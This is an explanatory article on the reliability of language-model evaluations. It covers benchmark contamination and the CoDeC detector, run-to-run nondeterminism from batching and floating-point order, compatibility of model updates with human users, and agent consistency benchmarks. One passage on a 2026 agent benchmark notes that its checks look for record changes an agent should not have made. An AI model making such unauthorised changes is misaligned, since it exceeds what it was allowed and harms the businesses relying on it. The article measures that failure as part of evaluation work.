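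NVIDIA is evaluating its own product. *Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B* (2025), the model's information page, marks the figures NVIDIA measured itself. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report, describes the model as more accurate on popular benchmarks than the similarly sized GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Outsiders can check NVIDIA's measurements by rerunning its recipes. But NVIDIA also chose the benchmarks and the competitors, and rerunning the recipes cannot show how the model would have done on tests it left out.

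### Contamination and CoDeC

A published test can also end up in the training data of later models. Balachandran and colleagues could not rule this out for Eureka's benchmarks. They argued that if a model had seen the questions and still did badly, the weakness was real. That is a good defence of the failures they found but a weaker one of the comparisons between models, because contamination may help one model more than another. As another safeguard, researchers can generate new versions of several tests, for example by using new authors in Kitab.

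CoDeC, the contamination detector that Nushi helped to develop at NVIDIA, tests for the problem directly. It relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The average logarithm of these probabilities measures the model's confidence in that text. For each example x in a dataset, CoDeC computes how this confidence changes when another example from the same dataset precedes x:

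Δ(x) = confidence in x with the added example − confidence in x alone

The contamination score is the percentage of examples for which Δ(x) is negative. If confidence falls on 850 of 1,000 examples, the score is 85%. Confidence can fall rather than just stay level because the added text may interfere with word sequences the model has memorised.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* validated its method, CoDeC, on 13 models whose training data are known. The researchers compared datasets that a model had trained on with ones published after its training ended. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing would give 50%. CoDeC reached 99.9%, while three established methods reached between 75.7% and 89.6%.

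In a second experiment, the researchers trained four models further on chosen datasets, and the score rose above 90% every time. After training on part of MMLU, a model also scored high on MMLU questions it had not seen. Such specialisation in a test's style still matters when judging how well the model will do elsewhere.

The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Lower scores are harder to interpret. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, partly because one example in a very varied dataset is little help in predicting the next. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers. Most of the more than 40 recent models scored well below 80% on common benchmarks, though a few came close or stood out from the rest.

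CoDeC gives a fairly stable score with about 100 examples, but some benchmarks have fewer. A score of 50% from the 30 problems in one AIME edition would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Adding labels such as "Question:" that were absent from the training data lowers the score even for a dataset the model has memorised, so a careless test could miss a leak. CoDeC also needs token probabilities, which are readily available for models with public weights. If a model returns only text, outsiders could only estimate them through many repeated queries. A buyer can use the score to tell which benchmark results to distrust, but not how many points of accuracy the model gained from contamination.

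## Measuring consistency across repeated runs and model updates

Most benchmark scores come from one run of one version of a model. A developer building a product on that model also needs to know whether a prompt that works today will still work tomorrow and after the next update. Balachandran and colleagues measured both kinds of consistency for the models in Eureka. Their work on updates builds on research Nushi co-wrote in 2019.

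### Three identical runs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt should produce the same output every time.

To measure consistency, Eureka ran each prompt three times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. It sampled 130 prompts from Kitab and 150 each from MMMU, IFEval and GeoMeter, a test of geometric reasoning about images. None of these tests uses a second language model as a judge, so any variation came from running the model under test.

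The disagreement rate is the share of prompts on which the three runs did not all have the same outcome (correct, incorrect or no valid answer). The researchers also computed the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how mixed they are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of runs with a given outcome. Three identical outcomes give an entropy of zero. Two right answers and one wrong give −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits. Gemini 1.5 Pro's outcomes varied across runs on 26% of the MMMU prompts. If those were all two-to-one splits, its average entropy should be 0.26 × 0.918, or about 0.24, which matches the figure the researchers report.

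With only two possible outcomes, as on IFEval, the most mixed result three runs can give is two against one. The maximum entropy is therefore 0.918, not the 1.5 given in the caption of the IFEval table. Entropy also adds no information on that test, since it equals the disagreement rate multiplied by 0.918.

| Disagreement rate | GeoMeter | MMMU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7% | 26.0% | 14.0% |
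| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% |

Gemini was much less consistent than GPT-4o on MMMU and much more consistent on GeoMeter. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's consistency on one task will hold on others.

Average scores don't reflect most of this variation. GPT-4 Turbo gave inconsistent answers to 29 of the 150 GeoMeter prompts (19.3%), but the standard error of its mean score was only 1.74 points. Some answers changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right, and the changes largely cancelled out. The small standard error helps when comparing models, but a user who asks the same question twice may still get different answers.

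Even the disagreement rate understates inconsistency, because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement and because three runs will miss many unstable prompts. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, three runs disagree on correctness with probability 3p(1 − p), so a prompt the model gets wrong one time in ten will show a disagreement only 27% of the time.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

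Balachandran and colleagues suspected that mixture-of-experts designs were a leading cause of inconsistency between runs. In these designs, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large, which don't use this design, were almost perfectly repeatable, while many people believed the less consistent commercial models did use it. But Llama 3.1 405B is not a mixture of experts either, and its results differed between runs on 3.3% of the IFEval prompts.

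Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a better explanation in September 2025. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and its software adds numbers in whatever order is fastest for the batch size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The numerical differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

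The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

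Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts, so the design does not make a model random, but it may make small differences worse. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains that a tiny numerical change can lead the router to pick different experts, which changes the rest of the computation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt in five batch settings and repeated the test five times. One ordinary model produced one distinct text and another produced two, while one mixture-of-experts model produced two and another produced an average of 3.8. The models also differed in size and software, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the design matters.

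If server load is a main cause, Eureka's disagreement rates partly reflect how companies hosted their models in 2024. The same model could be more or less consistent when hosted by another provider or run at another time of day.

Hardware can also affect consistency. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. One was a reasoning model, trained to write out long solutions before answering. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three of the 30 problems. For a comparable model without this training, the standard deviation was 1.71 points. Long solutions offer more chances for a near tie between possible next tokens to be resolved differently, and Yuan and colleagues found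 that near ties were common in reasoning models. When they used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the variation on AIME almost disappeared.

The remedies slow models down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version, about 62% longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, another program for running models, cut the overhead to about 34%. The slowdown varies with the model and hardware, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in the number of tokens SGLang processes per second. A newer system, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it. That would suit a company that has to reproduce its evaluations exactly but can tolerate some variation in everyday chats.

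### When a better model makes a worse partner

An update can change a system's answers on purpose, and those changes can cause problems even when they make the system more accurate. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines people who make decisions after seeing an AI system's recommendation. With experience, they learn when to trust the system and when to overrule it. If an update introduces errors in cases where they have learned to trust it, the team can do worse than before.

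Suppose a system diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and misdiagnoses the other 100, who are the only ones with blurred scans. The doctor knows this and decides those 100 cases without the system, getting 90 right, so the team is correct for 990 patients. An update then fixes 80 of the errors on blurred scans but adds 30 errors scattered among the clear ones. The system's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but if the doctor keeps working the same way, the team is now correct for 870 + 90 = 960 patients. Learning where the updated system fails won't help the doctor much if nothing distinguishes the 30 clear scans it now gets wrong from the rest.

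Bansal and colleagues measure consistency across model updates with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. If the old model gave 900 correct answers and the new model gets 870 of those right, the score is 870/900, or 96.7%. Every new error lowers the score equally, although an error matters less if the user would have overruled the system anyway.

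The researchers showed that an update which improves the AI can hurt the team, and found on three high-stakes classification tasks that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy is to penalise new errors during training. In simple form, the new model minimises

ordinary loss + λ × loss on the examples that the old model got right

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. Raising λ makes the new model keep more of the old one's correct answers, but usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. Adjusting λ requires training the model, so a company that rents a model over the internet can measure the new errors but can't reduce them this way.

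### Progress and regress in Eureka

For foundation models, Balachandran and colleagues used two simpler measures. Progress is the share of examples on which the new version does better than the old one, and regress is the share on which it does worse. When answers are either right or wrong, progress minus regress equals the change in accuracy. In the hospital example, progress is 8% and regress is 3%, so accuracy rises by five percentage points.

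Kitab's scores are percentages, so the researchers counted only changes of at least ten points. The table shows how three updates affected two of these scores, the satisfaction rate and completeness (the share of qualifying books that the model listed).

| Update | Satisfaction: progress | Satisfaction: regress | Completeness: progress | Completeness: regress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.1% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 11.7% |
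| GPT-4 1106 Preview to GPT-4o | 26.4% | 17.0% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

GPT-4o was more likely to improve the accuracy of a list than to worsen it, but it was also more likely to leave out books that belonged on it. The update would have helped an app that suggests a few books to read and harmed one that compiles full bibliographies.

On MMMU, GPT-4o scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo. Gains and losses on individual questions nearly cancelled out in every discipline, so the two averages do not show how much changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 3 Opus in every discipline but did worse on 5% to 15% of the questions.

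### How much of the regress is noise

Randomness would produce some measured regress even if the provider replaced a model with an exact copy. Balachandran and colleagues list randomness among the possible causes of regress, but their tables do not separate it from the effects of the update. Their repeated runs allow a rough estimate of how much it contributes.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is p(1 − p), which is a third of the chance that three runs disagree. Claude 3 Opus's three runs disagreed on 5.3% of the sampled MMMU questions, so replacing the model with a copy of itself would produce an apparent regress of about 1.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's variation would produce about 2.2%. Both figures are well below most of the observed 5% to 15% regress, so most of it is probably real.

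The comparison between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o is less clear. GPT-4 Turbo's disagreement rate of 10.7% implies that noise alone would produce, on average, about 3.6% apparent regress and the same amount of apparent progress. The researchers also found equal gains and losses. Only regress or progress well above 3.6% is good evidence that the update changed anything. These estimates are uncertain because 10.7% of the sample is only 16 questions.

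On Kitab, an exact copy of the model would also gain and lose completeness on about equally many queries. Noise therefore cannot explain why GPT-4o's regress exceeded its progress by 8.6 points, though noise may account for part of the 20.1%.

A direct test is to run both versions several times on every prompt. Suppose a prompt succeeds five times out of five on the old version and zero out of five on the new one. If its true success rate were 50% on both, that result would occur about once in a thousand times, so the update is a much more likely cause. A change from three successes to two is only weak evidence that the update had an effect. For a whole test set, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether improvements tend to be larger or more frequent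 than regressions.

Verma used a similar control when testing two programs for computing attention. Switching programs changed the text on 52% to 55% of prompts, while repeating a run with the same program changed it on only 0.86%, so nearly all the difference came from the switch. Yet with the longer of two limits on answer length, accuracy was 90.2% with one program and 92.6% with the other, so most changes in wording didn't affect whether the final answer was correct.

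### Reasoning models vary in accuracy and cost

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, again including Nushi, extended the repeated runs to harder problems in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025). They tested nine models, five of them reasoning models, on eight tasks that included mathematics, calendar planning and finding the shortest route between cities. They planned to run every question five times, mostly at a high temperature so that the answers would differ. A few combinations of model and task had fewer runs, in one case because Google began retiring Gemini 2.0 Pro during the study.

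The researchers summarised the five answers in several ways:

- **Average** is the usual accuracy over all five runs.
- **Best-of-5** counts a question as correct if at least one answer is right.
- **Worst-of-5** counts it as correct only if all five are right.

Worst-of-5 accuracy was 10 to 20 points below the average across models and tasks. That is a large drop for anyone who needs the right answer every time, but it would be much larger if every question were equally uncertain. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would get a question right in all five runs only 33% of the time, 47 points below its average. The smaller observed gap means that many questions were reliably easy or reliably hard for a given model, and the rest accounted for most of the variation.

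Reasoning models also introduced what the researchers call cost non-determinism. Providers usually charge by the token, and a reasoning model may use many more tokens on one attempt at a question than on the next. This happened even on questions that a model always answered correctly, most noticeably with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a developer may not be able to predict the bill or the waiting time for a request that always succeeds. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this. In Yuan and colleagues' AIME tests with 16-bit numbers, the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens between hardware set-ups.

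Best-of-5 is an upper limit on what any method of choosing among the five answers could achieve, because the study assumes a perfect checker that already knows the right answer. Users would not necessarily get this score by asking five times, since someone still has to pick out the right answer. How close a real system can get depends on the task. Software can quickly check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle, but proving that a route is the shortest is as hard as finding it.

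A best-of-5 score is an especially generous upper limit on multiple-choice tests, because a model can guess the right option. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's best-of-5 score was within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average. The researchers took this as a sign that training a conventional model to select its best answers could bring it close to the leading reasoning models. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, and the best models averaged 76% to 78%. Although GPT-4o was not guessing at random, the small gap is poor evidence that it had found multi-step solutions worth learning from.

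*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that success within a fixed number of attempts, such as best-of-5, describes the current model and neither predicts nor limits its performance after more training.

### Agents in 2026

Consistency matters more when a model acts as an agent, changing bookings or paying refunds, because a bad attempt may do damage before anyone can retry. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Software checked the resulting records, including for changes the agent should not have made.

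| Model | Average success | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points on average success and by 30 points on tasks completed every time. The second gap is larger because about 71% of Claude's successes were on tasks it never failed, compared with 31% for Kimi-K3 (the second column divided by the first). Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but few of them every time. Some of the variation may come from the test, because the simulated customers' replies can also differ between attempts.

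An agent can also fail consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages. In a group of tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. The same failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so retrying would not have helped much.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent gets consistent results across runs, and also whether it takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money. If an agent reaches the same correct refund in different ways, an auditor will find its work harder to check. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting an agent's success rate from a single run, which cannot show how much results vary.

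### When variation is useful

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that deterministic output is harmful and that variability is essential to these systems. The 2025 study supports part of this view. Repeated attempts, with help from a checker that knew the answers, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on easy route-finding problems from 42% to 95%. Identical attempts would not have improved it. Variability is also useful when a writer asks for several options, such as ten possible titles.

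But a developer can get varied answers without letting server load affect them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a random seed controls which tokens the software draws, while repeatable arithmetic keeps the underlying probabilities the same. With both, a developer can use ten seeds to get ten different answers, then reuse one of those seeds to reproduce an answer that caused a problem.
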